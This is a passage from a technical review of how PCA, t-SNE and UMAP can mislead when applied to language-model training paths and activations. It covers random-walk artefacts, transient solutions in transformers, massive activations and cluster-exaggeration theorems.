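at every checkpoint $t$ except the first and last, where one neighbour is missing. Cosines solve this equation and also fit the two ends:

$$u_t = \cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k (t-\tfrac12)}{n}\right), \qquad \mu_k = 2 - 2\cos\frac{\pi k}{n}, \qquad k = 1, 2, \dots, n-1.$$

The eigenvalues of $G$ are $1/\mu_k$, which is close to $n^2/\pi^2k^2$ when $k$ is much smaller than $n$. They add up to $(n^2-1)/6$. Dividing one by the other gives the explained variance of component $k$ in a long walk:

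$$\rho_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}.$$

The first four components of a random walk explain 61, 15, 7 and 4 percent of the variance. The first two together explain 76 percent, which Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein round up to about 80. It takes 61 components to explain 99 percent, however many thousands of dimensions the space has. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the formula closely.

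The path also has a fixed shape. If $\theta$ runs from 0 to $\pi$ over the course of the walk, the first two coordinates are

$$p = a\cos\theta, \qquad q = \frac{a}{2}\cos 2\theta = \frac{p^2}{a} - \frac{a}{2},$$

where $a$ depends on the length of the walk. This is a parabola. The path moves steadily from one side of the plot to the other, while its second coordinate falls until exactly halfway and then rises again. Someone looking at the plot could easily conclude that training had two phases, with the change at the midpoint. The third component turns twice, one third and two thirds of the way through, and could suggest three phases. Plotting any two components against each other gives a curve of this family, known as Lissajous curves.

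A real change of phase can look almost the same as a random walk. Suppose a model moves at constant speed in one direction for the first half of training and in a perpendicular direction for the second half. The first two principal components then explain 80 and 20 percent of the variance, and the plot shows a V with its corner at the midpoint. With some noise added, the V is hard to distinguish from a random walk's parabola.

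Cosines and distances computed from the full vectors can distinguish the two cases without PCA. On the V-shaped path, steps within the same half point in the same direction, so the cosine between them is 1. In the random walk, the cosine is close to 0 for every pair of steps. Doubling the number of steps between two checkpoints doubles the distance between them on a straight stretch, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 in a random walk.

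### Where the assumptions fail

Some departures from a pure random walk change the projection very little. If the walk also drifts at a constant rate in one direction, the first component mostly follows the drift and the others look like those of a walk without drift. If each step keeps some momentum from the last, the formula still holds for long walks.

A random walk behaves differently if each step also removes a fraction $\alpha$ of its distance to a fixed point. It resembles a free walk for roughly $1/(\alpha(2-\alpha))$ steps, or about 500 when $\alpha = 0.001$. After that, it wanders at a nearly constant distance from the point, and the leading principal components explain more equal shares of the variance.

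Unequal steps matter most for plots of training, because learning rates change and researchers rarely space their checkpoints evenly. One case has an exact solution for long walks. Let $x$ run from 0 at the first checkpoint to 1 at the last, and let the step length shrink in proportion to $1/(1+x)^2$, so that the last step is a quarter as long as the first. The first three components still explain 61, 15 and 7 percent of the variance, but the turn in the second component moves from halfway to one third of the way through the checkpoints. If the pattern is reversed, so that the steps grow fourfold, the turn moves to two thirds.

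Uneven spacing between checkpoints can have this effect on its own. A random walk travels $\sqrt{m}$ times as far in $m$ steps as in one, so if the gaps between saved checkpoints widen sixteenfold during training, the distances between neighbouring checkpoints grow fourfold. If the distances grow as in the mirror-image case, the turn comes two thirds of the way through the list of checkpoints, which is 34 percent of the way through training. With evenly spaced checkpoints, the same walk turns at 50 percent. So a turning point that moves when researchers choose different checkpoints is poor evidence of an event in training.

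Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared their formula with the weights of ResNet-50, an image classifier. It has about 25 million weights, so they first projected these at random to 30,000 dimensions. Over 1,500 consecutive steps in the middle of training, the plots looked almost identical to those of a random walk, except that the first component was larger, as a drift would cause. Over the whole run, they resembled a walk with shrinking steps. The network reached 71 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, so a path can look like a random walk even when the network is learning a great deal.

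### Phantom oscillations in other smooth data

Shinn described the same effect for smooth data in general in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), a paper aimed mainly at neuroscientists. When the similarity between two measurements depends only on how far apart in time they are, the table of similarities has the same value along each diagonal. The eigenvectors of such a table are close to sine and cosine waves, so PCA returns oscillations even if nothing in the data oscillates. In their commentary on Shinn's paper, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), Dyer and Kording conclude that PCA optimises for particular statistical features of the data, which may not correspond to the most intuitive explanation.

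Small differences in timing can have a similar effect. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives an example in which every neuron produces the same bell-shaped response $z(t)$, scaled by $a_i$ and shifted in time by a small amount $\tau_i$. The response of neuron $i$ is then

$$y_i(t) = a_i z(t+\tau_i) \approx a_i z(t) + a_i\tau_i z'(t).$$

Without the shifts, one component would describe all the neurons. The shifts add a second component to the PCA, shaped like the derivative $z'(t)$, which rises and then dips below zero. A second component could also appear for a language model simply because many of its outputs follow the same learning curve but improve at slightly different times.

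### A transient solution in transformers

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, used path plots on a task where they knew two possible solutions in advance. Each input is a sequence of 16 examples. Each example pairs a random eight-dimensional vector $x$ with a number $y = t\cdot x + \text{noise}$, where the hidden vector $t$, called the task, stays the same throughout the sequence. The model predicts each $y$ from its $x$ and the earlier examples. During training, the tasks come from a fixed list of $M$ vectors.

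One solution is ridge regression, which works for any task. If the rows of $X$ are the earlier inputs and $Y$ holds their answers, it estimates the task as

$$\hat t_{\text{ridge}} = (X^{\top}X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^{\top}Y,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The other solution memorises the list and takes a weighted average of the $M$ known tasks, with more weight on those that fit the earlier examples:

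$$\hat t_{\text{mem}} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m t_m, \qquad w_m \propto \exp\Bigl(-\tfrac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - t_m\cdot x_j)^2\Bigr).$$

With $M=1$, for instance, the model ignores the examples and always uses the one task it was trained on. Memorising gives the lowest possible error on the training tasks but does badly on new ones.

Carroll and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer for 150,000 steps at each of 24 settings, with the number of training tasks $M$ ranging from 1 to 32,768, plus one model that received a new task every time. Models with up to 128 tasks ended close to the memorising solution, and models with 362 or more ended close to ridge regression, the general solution. For $M$ between 16 and 128, the models approached ridge regression and then moved away from it, and their error on new tasks fell towards that of ridge regression and then rose. Panwar and colleagues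 had reported this pattern earlier, and Carroll and colleagues call it "transient ridge".

The path plot uses model outputs, not activations. Carroll and colleagues gave every checkpoint the same 512 sequences, all based on a task in every model's training set. Each checkpoint's 16 predictions per sequence form a vector of 8,192 numbers. They fitted one PCA to all checkpoints of all models, then added the two ideal solutions, ridge regression and memorising, to the plot. The first component followed each model's error on these sequences, and so roughly its progress in training. The second followed the difference between the two ideal solutions. As $M$ increased towards 128, the paths bent further towards ridge regression before turning to the memorising solution.

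A random walk could produce a bend like this. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this and say they interpret the turning points as meaningful only because the error on new tasks shows the same trend. Measuring that error requires no projection and uses different inputs. The timing also supports their interpretation. The error on new tasks was lowest at step 2,570 for $M=16$, step 9,200 for $M=64$ and step 14,700 for $M=128$, and the second component turned at about the same steps. Every model had the same checkpoint schedule, so the schedule alone can't explain why the turns came at different times.

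Two further results support this. Carroll and colleagues measured distances between the models' outputs and the ideal solutions in all 8,192 dimensions and identified which models came close to ridge regression at the point of lowest error. They also found that the second component depended most on predictions early in a sequence, where the two solutions differ most.

The plot is less reliable as a general map of training. Its two components explain 27.5 percent of the variance, so most of the movement lies outside the plane. If the models were 24 independent random walks of equal size from one starting point, the first two components would explain only about 7 percent, because each walk would move in its own directions. The models therefore share directions of change, although any set of models learning similar tasks probably would. The plot also depends on the choice of checkpoints. Carroll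 and colleagues combined evenly and logarithmically spaced checkpoints. Using only the logarithmic ones gave a similar plot, but using only the evenly spaced ones gave a fairly different one.

They explain the detour through a trade-off between error and complexity. In Bayesian statistics, the preferred solution after $n$ samples is approximately the one with the smaller value of

$$n\,\ell + \lambda \log n,$$

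where $\ell$ is the solution's average loss and $\lambda$ measures its complexity. Suppose memorising lowers the loss by 0.01 but raises $\lambda$ by 10. The simpler solution wins until $n$ reaches about 9,100, and memorising wins after that. Estimates of $\lambda$ for the trained transformers fit this account in part. They rose with $M$ and passed the value for ridge regression at around the settings where the detour appeared, but levelled off above $M=32$. The theory also implies that every model with a finite list should eventually memorise it, yet those with 362 or more tasks never left ridge regression during training. Carroll and colleagues leave this unexplained.

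### Building a matched null

The formula for equal steps gives a first check on any path, but real paths have steps of very different lengths. A better null model keeps the properties of the observed path that aren't being tested and randomises the rest. Researchers compute the steps between consecutive points, randomise them in one of the ways below, add them up into a new path, and run the same PCA on it. Repeating this perhaps 1,000 times shows how much the explained variances and turning points vary by chance.

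| How to randomise the steps | What stays the same | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Give each step a random direction | Step lengths and their order | Whether the path does more than wander |
| Reverse each step with probability one half | Step lengths, their order, and the lines along which the path moves | Whether the path keeps moving the same way along those lines |
| Shuffle the order of the steps | All the steps, and the start and end points | Whether the order of events matters |

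In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) kept a language model's weights fixed and optimised a single vector, placed before the text, until the model could reproduce the first token of a passage from that vector. They then optimised it for two tokens, then three, and so on, starting each time from the previous vector. The vectors for successive lengths form a path with one point per token.

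Between 30 and 100 components explain 99 percent of the variance in these paths, which lie in spaces with 2,048 to 4,096 dimensions. Tarasov and colleagues therefore describe the paths as low-dimensional, but a random walk with equal steps would also need only about 60 components. The table compares their averages with the values the random-walk formula gives for paths of the same length.

| Model | Points in the path | Components for 99 percent, observed | Components for 99 percent, random walk |
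|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 214 | 31 | 57 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 335 | 33 | 59 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 430 | 50 | 60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,438 | 83 | 61 |

In the three smaller models, the paths use fewer directions than a random walk with equal steps, which suggests some real structure, but in Llama-3.1-8B they use more. For one path of 1,000 tokens in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the first two components explained 65.7 percent of the variance, less than the 76 percent expected from a random walk. Although 83 components is a small number compared with 4,096 dimensions, it is therefore not evidence of unusually simple structure in the largest model.

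Using random walks with the same step lengths as the real paths would probably change these comparisons. Tarasov and colleagues found that the path alternates between runs of easy tokens and occasional leaps. A leap concentrates variance in one direction. In a random walk of 100 points, making the middle step ten times as long as the others raises the first component's share of the variance from 61 percent to at least 80 percent. A walk with matched step lengths would therefore probably need fewer than 60 components. The smaller models would then look less unusual, and the excess in Llama-3.1-8B would grow. Tarasov and colleagues have released their paths, so other researchers can test this.

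The number of points also limits the number of components. When Tarasov and colleagues added 32 tokens at a time in SmolLM2-1.7B, the number of components fell from 33 to just under 10. But these paths have only about a dozen points, and twelve points never require more than eleven components. A fair comparison of the two procedures requires, for each one, a null with the same number of points.

In another experiment, they started from the same vector with different learning rates and reached different vectors that reproduced the passage equally well. These solutions were about 1.5 times as far from one another as from their common starting point, and lay in mostly unrelated directions. So even if a path has few dimensions, the set of good solutions may have many.

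### Paths through the layers

Researchers can draw the same kind of path through the layers of a single checkpoint, with one point for the residual stream after each layer. Each layer adds an update to the stream, so this path is also a running sum. LLaMA-7B has 32 layers, so its path has 33 points, counting the vector that enters the first layer. If the updates were random, independent and equally long, the first two components would explain 61 and 15 percent of the variance even for such a short path, and the curve would turn after layer 16. If later layers added longer updates, the curve would turn later.

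A smooth curve with a bend in the middle layers could thus appear without any change in what the layers do. It would also appear in several models, because they all add their updates to a running sum. In a real transformer, each layer's update depends on the earlier ones, so the random walk serves only as a baseline. It is an open question how many of the smooth layer paths seen in finished language models would differ from random walks with the same step lengths. Without this comparison, the bend in such a path can't count as evidence of a transition between early and late processing.

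Unlike the shape of the path, interventions can provide evidence that updates depend on where the vector is. In a random walk, a displacement at one layer would carry through unchanged to the last, because the later updates would be the same wherever the vector was. In *Transformer Dynamics*, displaced vectors partly returned, which is evidence that real updates do depend on position. This does not establish that a bend in the plotted path marks a change in the computation.

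## GPT-2 and LLaMA: structure caused by position and vector length

Some patterns recur across language models because of how transformers are built or a token's position in the text. Several appear in Ning and colleagues' plots of two fully trained models, GPT-2 and LLaMA-7B. The researchers ran long passages from old books through both models and recorded vectors at six points in every block.

They call the first model GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, but number its blocks from 0 to 11. GPT-2 Large has 36 blocks and GPT-2 small has 12, so the plots almost certainly show GPT-2 small. Ning and colleagues repeat both the name and the block numbers in the later blog version. They treat blocks 2 to 8 as intermediate. Those blocks are in the middle of GPT-2 small but in the first quarter of GPT-2 Large, so anyone repeating the work needs to know which model they used.

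### Very long vectors at the first position

In the middle blocks of both models, the residual-stream vector at the first token position is far longer than the vectors at other positions. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) traces this kind of length to a few numbers within the vector. It defines a massive activation as a number whose size exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median size in that layer.

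In LLaMA2-7B, the largest activation was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. At most four of about 40,000 activations were massive, and they always occurred in the same two of the vector's 4,096 entries. An ordinary vector, with entries near the median size, has a length of about 20, so a single massive activation can make a vector more than 100 times as long as its neighbours.

The location of massive activations depends on the model. GPT-2 and LLaMA2-13B have them only at the first token. LLaMA2-7B also has them at the first full stop or line break, and Mixtral-8x7B also has them at some words such as "and" and "of".

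The values of the massive activations hardly depend on the text. Across 100 passages, the largest one in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. When Sun and colleagues set the massive activations to zero in one layer, average accuracy on five question sets fell from 69 to 37 percent. Setting them to their average values left accuracy unchanged. Sun and colleagues conclude that the activations work as constant terms. Attention in later layers also concentrates on the tokens that carry them, which researchers call attention sinks. The model therefore needs these long vectors, but they contain very little information about what a passage says.

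Most tokens produce a long vector in LLaMA-7B's first position, even without the special start token that normally precedes every text. Ning and colleagues found this by giving the model each token in its vocabulary alone. When they gave it the letter "e" repeated many times, the vectors after the start token stayed fairly short for about 100 positions, then grew until they were nearly as long as the first one. Position is the main cause of long vectors in ordinary text, but unusual text can also produce them at later positions.

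*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) helps explain why so many layers show the same outlier. It reports that massive activations arise in early layers of Pythia-160M and that the residual stream then carries them forward. In networks without residual connections, they still arose early but largely did not reach later layers.

### How one long vector takes over PCA

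Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved a lower bound on the effect. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first vector $x_0$, and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Along the direction of $x_0$, the squared coordinates add up to $M$ from $x_0$ itself plus $\alpha R$ from the other vectors. Here $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the others line up with $x_0$. Uncentred PCA picks the direction with the largest such sum, so the first component's share of the total is at least

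$$\frac{M+\alpha R}{M+R}.$$

If 1,000 ordinary vectors have length 1 and one vector perpendicular to them has length 100, then $M = 10{,}000$, $R = 1{,}000$ and $\alpha = 0$, and the first component holds 10/11, or 91 percent. In a plot wide enough to show the long vector, the ordinary vectors all lie within 1 percent of the axis length from the origin and look like a single dot. Adding more passages of the same length doesn't dilute the effect, because each adds a long vector in nearly the same direction.

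The table shows what common remedies do if the ordinary vectors have a mean of zero and spread evenly over 100 directions.

| Preparation | First component's share (percent) | Effective rank | Information lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 2 | None |
| Subtract the mean | 91 | 2 | Position of the whole cloud |
| Drop the first position | 1 | 100 | The first token |
| Scale every vector to length 1 | 1 | 100 | All differences in length |

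Centring barely helps, because one vector in 1,001 moves the mean by only 0.1 of an ordinary vector's length. Dropping the first position works if no other vector is long. In a model like LLaMA2-7B, the vector at the first full stop would remain, and if it were also 100 times longer than the rest, the first component would still account for 91 percent of the variance. It is safer to look at the lengths of all the vectors before deciding what to drop.

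Scaling vectors to unit length removes every outlier's extra length at once. Ning and colleagues found that ordinary vectors in both models also grow longer from layer to layer, which made the later layers dominate their unscaled plots. Scaling removes this growth too. However, the outlying first-position vectors from 64 passages point in almost the same direction, so after scaling they nearly coincide, and UMAP or a clustering algorithm may show them as a tight cluster.

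Ning and colleagues removed the first position or scaled the vectors in their main PCA plots, but without centring, the first component still tends to follow the mean. Suppose all vectors have length 1 and the average cosine between them is 0.64. Their mean then has length 0.8, and the first component accounts for at least 64 percent of the total sum of squares, even if the vectors share no other structure. Differences between tokens may then appear only from the second component onwards.

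Long vectors at the first position can't have produced the three phases that Li and colleagues found in Pythia and OLMo-2, because the team recorded only the last token of each passage. Those vectors could distort effective rank when researchers compute it over all the tokens in a passage (see the effective-rank column).

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues computed the entropy used to calculate effective rank in this way and found that it drops steeply in the middle layers of several models. To test the cause, they removed the first MLP's output at the first token of LLaMA3-8B. The long vector and the attention sinks disappeared, and the entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. This is strong evidence that one token causes most of the drop.

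The low entropy is weaker evidence for the broader claim that the middle layers compress information, because the first token's long vector lowers the entropy even if the other vectors stay as spread out as before. Computing the entropy without the first token would show whether the model compresses the other vectors too.

### When the long vectors appear in Pythia

In *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025) followed massive activations through the training of nine Pythia models. At 37 or more checkpoints per model, they divided the largest number in each layer by the median, averaged over ten passages. The models had no massive activations before training. By the end, the highest ratio was 83 in the 14-million-parameter model, 2,350 at 1.4 billion and 3,200 at 12 billion. The smallest model therefore never met the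 original definition, though it had a similar but smaller spike.

In most middle layers, the ratio was still rising slowly when training ended. In the first few and last few layers, it rose quickly, peaked and then declined. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues suggest that the peak marks a change between two stages of learning. This interpretation seems premature, since the ratio also falls if ordinary activations grow while the largest stays the same.

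An earlier analysis, Conjecture's *Basic facts about language models during training* (2023), plotted the largest values rather than their ratios to the median, in Pythia models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. These values rose quickly, peaked and slowly declined. This may be consistent with the rising ratios in the middle layers, because the ratio rises if the median falls faster than the largest value.

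Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues give the best available estimate of the onset. In Pythia models with 410 million, 6.9 billion and 12 billion parameters, the long first vector, the attention sinks and the drop in entropy were all present by about step 1,000. But they ran the models on a single maths problem, and their previous checkpoint was step 1, so the onset could have come at any point in between. EleutherAI has released ten checkpoints from steps 1 to 512, which other researchers could use to narrow this range.

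Misreadings are likely because linear classifiers for parts of speech and similar tasks also began to improve around step 1,000 in the PolyPythias runs. A plot that includes the first position could change abruptly at the same time for an unrelated reason. In the example with 1,000 ordinary vectors, the long vector's direction holds 9 percent of the total when its length is 10, 47 percent at length 30 and 91 percent at length 100. Steady growth of one vector would look like a sudden reorganisation of the whole space. Repeating the fit without the long vectors is an easy way to check for this.

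### GPT-2's position helix

GPT-2 learns one vector for each position in the text and adds it to the embedding of the token at that position before the first block. Earlier researchers had found that these position vectors form a kind of helix. Ning and colleagues looked for the same shape in the residual stream. They scaled the residual stream vectors to unit length and averaged them over 128 passages and the intermediate layers, which gave one point for each of the 1,024 positions. They then plotted all 15 pairs of the first six principal components.

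Every pair showed a wavy pattern, which Ning and colleagues take as a sign that the helix extends through many dimensions. But these 1,024 points form a path, and PCA produces waves even from a random walk. The explained variances would help to distinguish a helix from a random walk. A helix with several full turns produces pairs of components with nearly equal variance, whereas a random walk's shares of variance fall steeply from the first component. The position table is also available, so researchers can test it directly for repeating frequencies, as Nanda and colleagues did for modular addition.

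Averaging across passages makes position look more important than it is for any single token. Suppose position accounts for 1 percent of the variance among individual vectors and the text for the other 99. Averaging over 128 independent passages reduces the text's contribution from 99 to 0.77 but leaves position's at 1, so position accounts for 56 percent of the remaining variance. The helix can therefore be real but have only a small effect on most tokens.

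Unlike GPT-2, LLaMA-7B has no learned table of position vectors. It uses rotary encoding, which rotates vectors inside the attention heads by an angle that depends on position, so that attention responds to the distance between tokens. In the first few components, the plots show a long tail of early positions leading into a dense cloud. Ning and colleagues could not tell whether rotary encoding causes the tail. It could also arise because each new token changes a longer context less, which makes later positions more alike. The shapeless cloud in the later components may partly be variation between the passages, since averaging over 64 of them still leaves an eighth of its standard deviation.

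Pythia models also use rotary encoding, so a GPT-2-style helix is not expected in their checkpoints. In a model with a learned position table, a helix could form during training and recur in every seed, but it would only show that the model had learned the order of positions.

### Attention outputs and MLP outputs

Ning and colleagues also plotted the outputs of attention and the MLP before the model adds them to the residual stream. In both models, attention outputs from the intermediate blocks fell in one region and MLP outputs in another, both with and without scaling to unit length.

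The PCA plots show averages over passages, which hides most of the overlap between individual vectors. The UMAP plots show the individual vectors. Ning and colleagues fitted UMAP to 100,000 of them and used it to place 500,000 others, and the regions were still distinct.

This separation shows which part of the network produced a vector, but nothing about the text. Some separation is likely in any network, because each component has its own weights and so its own average output. That doesn't fully explain why attention outputs from different blocks lie close together, since unrelated averages would put each block's outputs in a different region. Running the same analysis on an untrained network would show how much of the pattern comes from training.

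### Clusters in trained and random GPT-2 Large

An informal study posted on an online forum included such a comparison, though for clusters of tokens. It started from a theorem by Geshkovski and colleagues about a simplified transformer that has only attention and normalisation, with every weight matrix set to the identity. Tokens gather in clusters as they pass through the layers of this network, and with enough layers they all merge into a single point.

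The study used nine texts of up to about 512 tokens, including prose, code and a long run of full stops. At each layer of GPT-2 Large, it scaled the token vectors to unit length and ran HDBSCAN with cosine distance. Any group of two or more tokens could count as a cluster. The control was GPT-2 Large with random weights of the same overall size as the trained ones.

Roughly 50 percent of tokens in the trained model belonged to a cluster. The share was similar or slightly higher in the random model, so it is not evidence that training creates clusters. The trained model had about 50 clusters, while the random model had fewer and tighter ones. By layer 5 of the random model, most pairs of tokens had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In the trained model, pairs this close came almost entirely from within the same cluster.

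The comparison makes it unlikely that architecture alone determines the number of clusters and the distances between them, but it does not rule out clusters that form by chance. When points are scattered uniformly at random in a high-dimensional space, about half of them belong to a pair of mutual nearest neighbours. With a minimum cluster size of two, HDBSCAN could turn many of these pairs into clusters. Running HDBSCAN on random points with the same covariance as the activations would give a baseline.

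The comparison also doesn't show that the clusters reflect meaning. A text of 450 tokens contains many commas and many copies of "the", and copies of the same token start from the same embedding. Half of the 450 tokens divided among 50 clusters is only four or five tokens per cluster, about what repeated words might produce. Counting how many clusters contain more than one kind of token would test this.

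The study concludes that the architecture pulls token representations together and that training changes the weights to counteract this. The random model's results fit the first claim. However, its random weights are as large as the trained ones and are not the weights from which training starts, so the comparison can't show what happened during training. Running the same analysis on Pythia checkpoints from step 0 onwards would directly test the claim about training.

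Two other findings may have simpler causes. Effective rank was about 250 in GPT-2 models of very different widths, possibly because it can't exceed the number of tokens and every model read the same texts. From layer 7 of the trained GPT-2 Large, unclustered tokens received almost 90 percent of the attention, although they made up only about half of all tokens. The study suggests that a single token in a fixed position could be responsible. GPT-2's first token is the obvious candidate because it is an attention sink. Repeating the measurement without that token would settle the question.

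## t-SNE and UMAP on data whose clusters are known

Nobody knows the true groups in a language model's activations, so it is hard to judge whether the clusters in a t-SNE or UMAP plot are accurate. Researchers have tested both methods on other data, where they could create the clusters themselves or compare the plot with the distances in the original data.

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) summarises several earlier theorems in favour of t-SNE. Linderman and Steinerberger proved in 2019 that round, well-separated clusters in the data appear as separate clusters in the plot. Arora, Hu and Kothari had proved a similar result for a broad class of cluster shapes in 2018. These theorems require the clusters to be strongly separated. Yang, Chen and Corander later found real datasets with clear clusters that t-SNE failed to show even after reasonable tuning,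 but these datasets did not meet the theorems' conditions.

The theorems predict what the plot will look like when the data are clustered, but someone looking at a plot has to infer the structure of the data from it. Bergam and colleagues proved that a reader can't tell from a t-SNE plot how strongly the clusters separate or how far away an outlier lies.

### Strong and weak clusters with the same plot

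Bergam and colleagues measure separation mainly with the silhouette score. For each point, let $a$ be its average distance to the other points in its cluster and $b$ its average distance to the points of the nearest other cluster. The point's score is

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

and the score of a dataset, $\bar S$, is the average over all points. It is near 1 for tight, distant clusters and near 0 when the clusters barely differ.

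Their first result is that for any clustered dataset $X$ and any $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, there is an "impostor" dataset $X_\epsilon$ with

$$\bar S(X_\epsilon) = \epsilon\,\bar S(X), \qquad \text{t-SNE}_\rho(X_\epsilon) = \text{t-SNE}_\rho(X).$$

Here $\text{t-SNE}_\rho(X)$ is the set of layouts at which gradient descent can stop when the perplexity is $\rho$. The equality holds for every $\rho$, so changing the perplexity does not reveal the impostor.

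The proof adds the same constant $C$ to every squared distance $d_{ij}^2$. In t-SNE's similarity formula, the constant cancels:

$$\frac{e^{-(d_{ij}^2+C)/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\ne i} e^{-(d_{ik}^2+C)/2\sigma_i^2}} = \frac{e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\ne i} e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}.$$

This is true for every width $\sigma_i$, so the search for the right perplexity also ends at the same widths. Suppose a point has two neighbours at squared distances of 1 and 4. With $\sigma_i=1$, the first similarity is $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5, times the second. Squared distances of 101 and 104 give the same ratio, even though the second neighbour is then only 1.5 percent further away than the first, instead of twice as far.

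The effect on a whole dataset can be large. The table describes 1,000 points in two equal groups, before and after adding 100 to every squared distance.

| | Original | Impostor |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance within a group | 1 | 101 |
| Squared distance between groups | 3 | 103 |
| Silhouette score | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Explained variance of the first principal component | 50 percent | 1 percent |
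| Possible t-SNE layouts | Same as impostor | Same as original |

In both datasets, the first principal component separates the two groups perfectly, so a PCA plot would also show two clean groups. The explained variance would show that the groups account for very little of the impostor's variance, but t-SNE has no comparable number.

Bergam and colleagues also built an impostor of a real dataset that describes each of 2,638 cells with 50 numbers. They shrank all the squared distances between cells, added 1 to each, and computed new coordinates from the results. The t-SNE plots of the two datasets were almost indistinguishable, although the distances in the impostor were nearly equal.

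The impostor keeps the order of the distances, so every cell has the same nearest neighbours as before. In this case the groups in the t-SNE plot exist in the data, but the plot does not show how small the differences between them are. Such differences can be too small to matter. Bergam and colleagues took 200 points that were all equally far apart, changed the squared distances by no more than about 1 percent, and obtained very different plots. They chose these changes deliberately, so random changes of the same size might not produce clusters.

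An exact impostor of $n$ points generally needs $n-1$ dimensions. A residual stream with 4,096 dimensions could therefore hold an impostor of 1,000 activation vectors but not one of 100,000. Reducing the data with PCA first, as many researchers do, also breaks the exact equality. Even after PCA, Bergam and colleagues obtained similar plots from datasets with very different cluster strengths.

Near-impostors can arise naturally, because noise spread evenly over thousands of directions adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance. This can help t-SNE show clusters that the noise would otherwise obscure, but it is a problem when researchers compare checkpoints. If training adds variance in many weak directions, as may happen while effective rank grows in Pythia and OLMo-2, the clusters can become much weaker relative to the total variance without any visible change between t-SNE plots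 made separately for each checkpoint.

### Distant outliers and a single added point

For outliers, Bergam and colleagues define $\alpha$ as the width of the widest empty gap separating one point from all the others, divided by the largest distance among those others (or by 1 if that distance is smaller than 1). They prove that in any layout where gradient descent can stop, $\alpha$ is at most 3.266 plus a term that vanishes as the number of points grows. This limit holds however extreme the outlier is in the data.

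The limit exists because each point's similarities to the others must add up to 1, even when its nearest neighbour is far away. After t-SNE makes the similarities symmetric, an outlier's similarities still add up to at least $1/(2n)$. Placing it too far from the other points would give it a smaller total in the plot, so gradient descent pulls it back.

In the earlier example with 1,000 vectors of length 1 and a perpendicular one of length 100, the long vector has an $\alpha$ of at least 50. In a t-SNE plot, $\alpha$ cannot exceed about 3.3, so the long vectors that dominate a PCA plot may go unnoticed in a t-SNE plot of the same activations. In practice, Bergam and colleagues seldom saw an $\alpha$ above 0.2 in t-SNE plots. In a set of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent records with the rest, while PCA mostly kept them apart.

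A single point near the centre of the data can distort a t-SNE plot more than a distant one. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed the two clusters. When they added one point at the mean of the data, the clusters disappeared from the t-SNE plot, while the PCA plot hardly changed.

The added point has this effect because two random points in a high-dimensional Gaussian cloud are about 1.4 times as far from each other as from the centre. The added point therefore became the nearest neighbour of most of the others and took up much of their similarity. Bergam and colleagues prove that, at a perplexity of 1, such a point can make a clustered and an unclustered dataset produce identical layouts. Experiments with ordinary perplexities and up to 5,000 points showed similar damage.

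They also tested vectors from RoBERTa, a transformer, for 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics. Adding 220 points between groups of articles halved the plot's silhouette score. Adding 1,100 distant outliers did not weaken the visible clusters. The first result could matter for ordinary plots of activations, since a researcher who includes the mean activation vector as a reference point would be adding the kind of point that lowered the score.

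### What carries over to UMAP

Bergam and colleagues prove these theorems only for t-SNE, but UMAP's formula gives it a related property. Each link weight depends on how much further away a neighbour is than the nearest one, so adding a constant to all the plain distances leaves the weights unchanged. For example, neighbours at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 get the same weights as neighbours at 101, 102, 103 and 104, even though the last in the second set is only 3 percent further away than the first.

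The other evidence on UMAP comes from experiments. UMAP showed similar clusters for the single-cell dataset and its impostor, but placed them differently. It also produced plots that differed greatly from each other when the input points were nearly equidistant. Adding one point at the centre changed the clusters less than in t-SNE, though adding several could change them considerably. Like t-SNE, UMAP hid distant outliers, but it tended to place them inside clusters, while t-SNE left them at the edges. The paper doesn't prove a limit on how far UMAP can place an outlier from the other points.

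UMAP can also split data that has no groups. Irizarry (2024), in *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers*, drew 100 points from a single normal distribution with three correlated variables, and the UMAP plot showed separate groups. In his second example, genetic data from several populations, UMAP put most Puerto Ricans and African Americans in two distinct clusters. PCA spread them between the European and West African samples without a clear gap, which fits the mixed ancestry of both populations better.

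### The dispute over single-cell data

Like researchers who study activations, biologists who measure gene activity in individual cells have thousands of numbers per point and no certain list of groups. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, compared t-SNE and UMAP plots with the original measurements. For each cell, they found its 30 nearest neighbours in the full data and in the plot, then computed the Jaccard distance between the two sets, which is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with nothing in common. The average distance was consistently above 0.7, which corresponds to fewer than about 14 shared neighbours out of 30.

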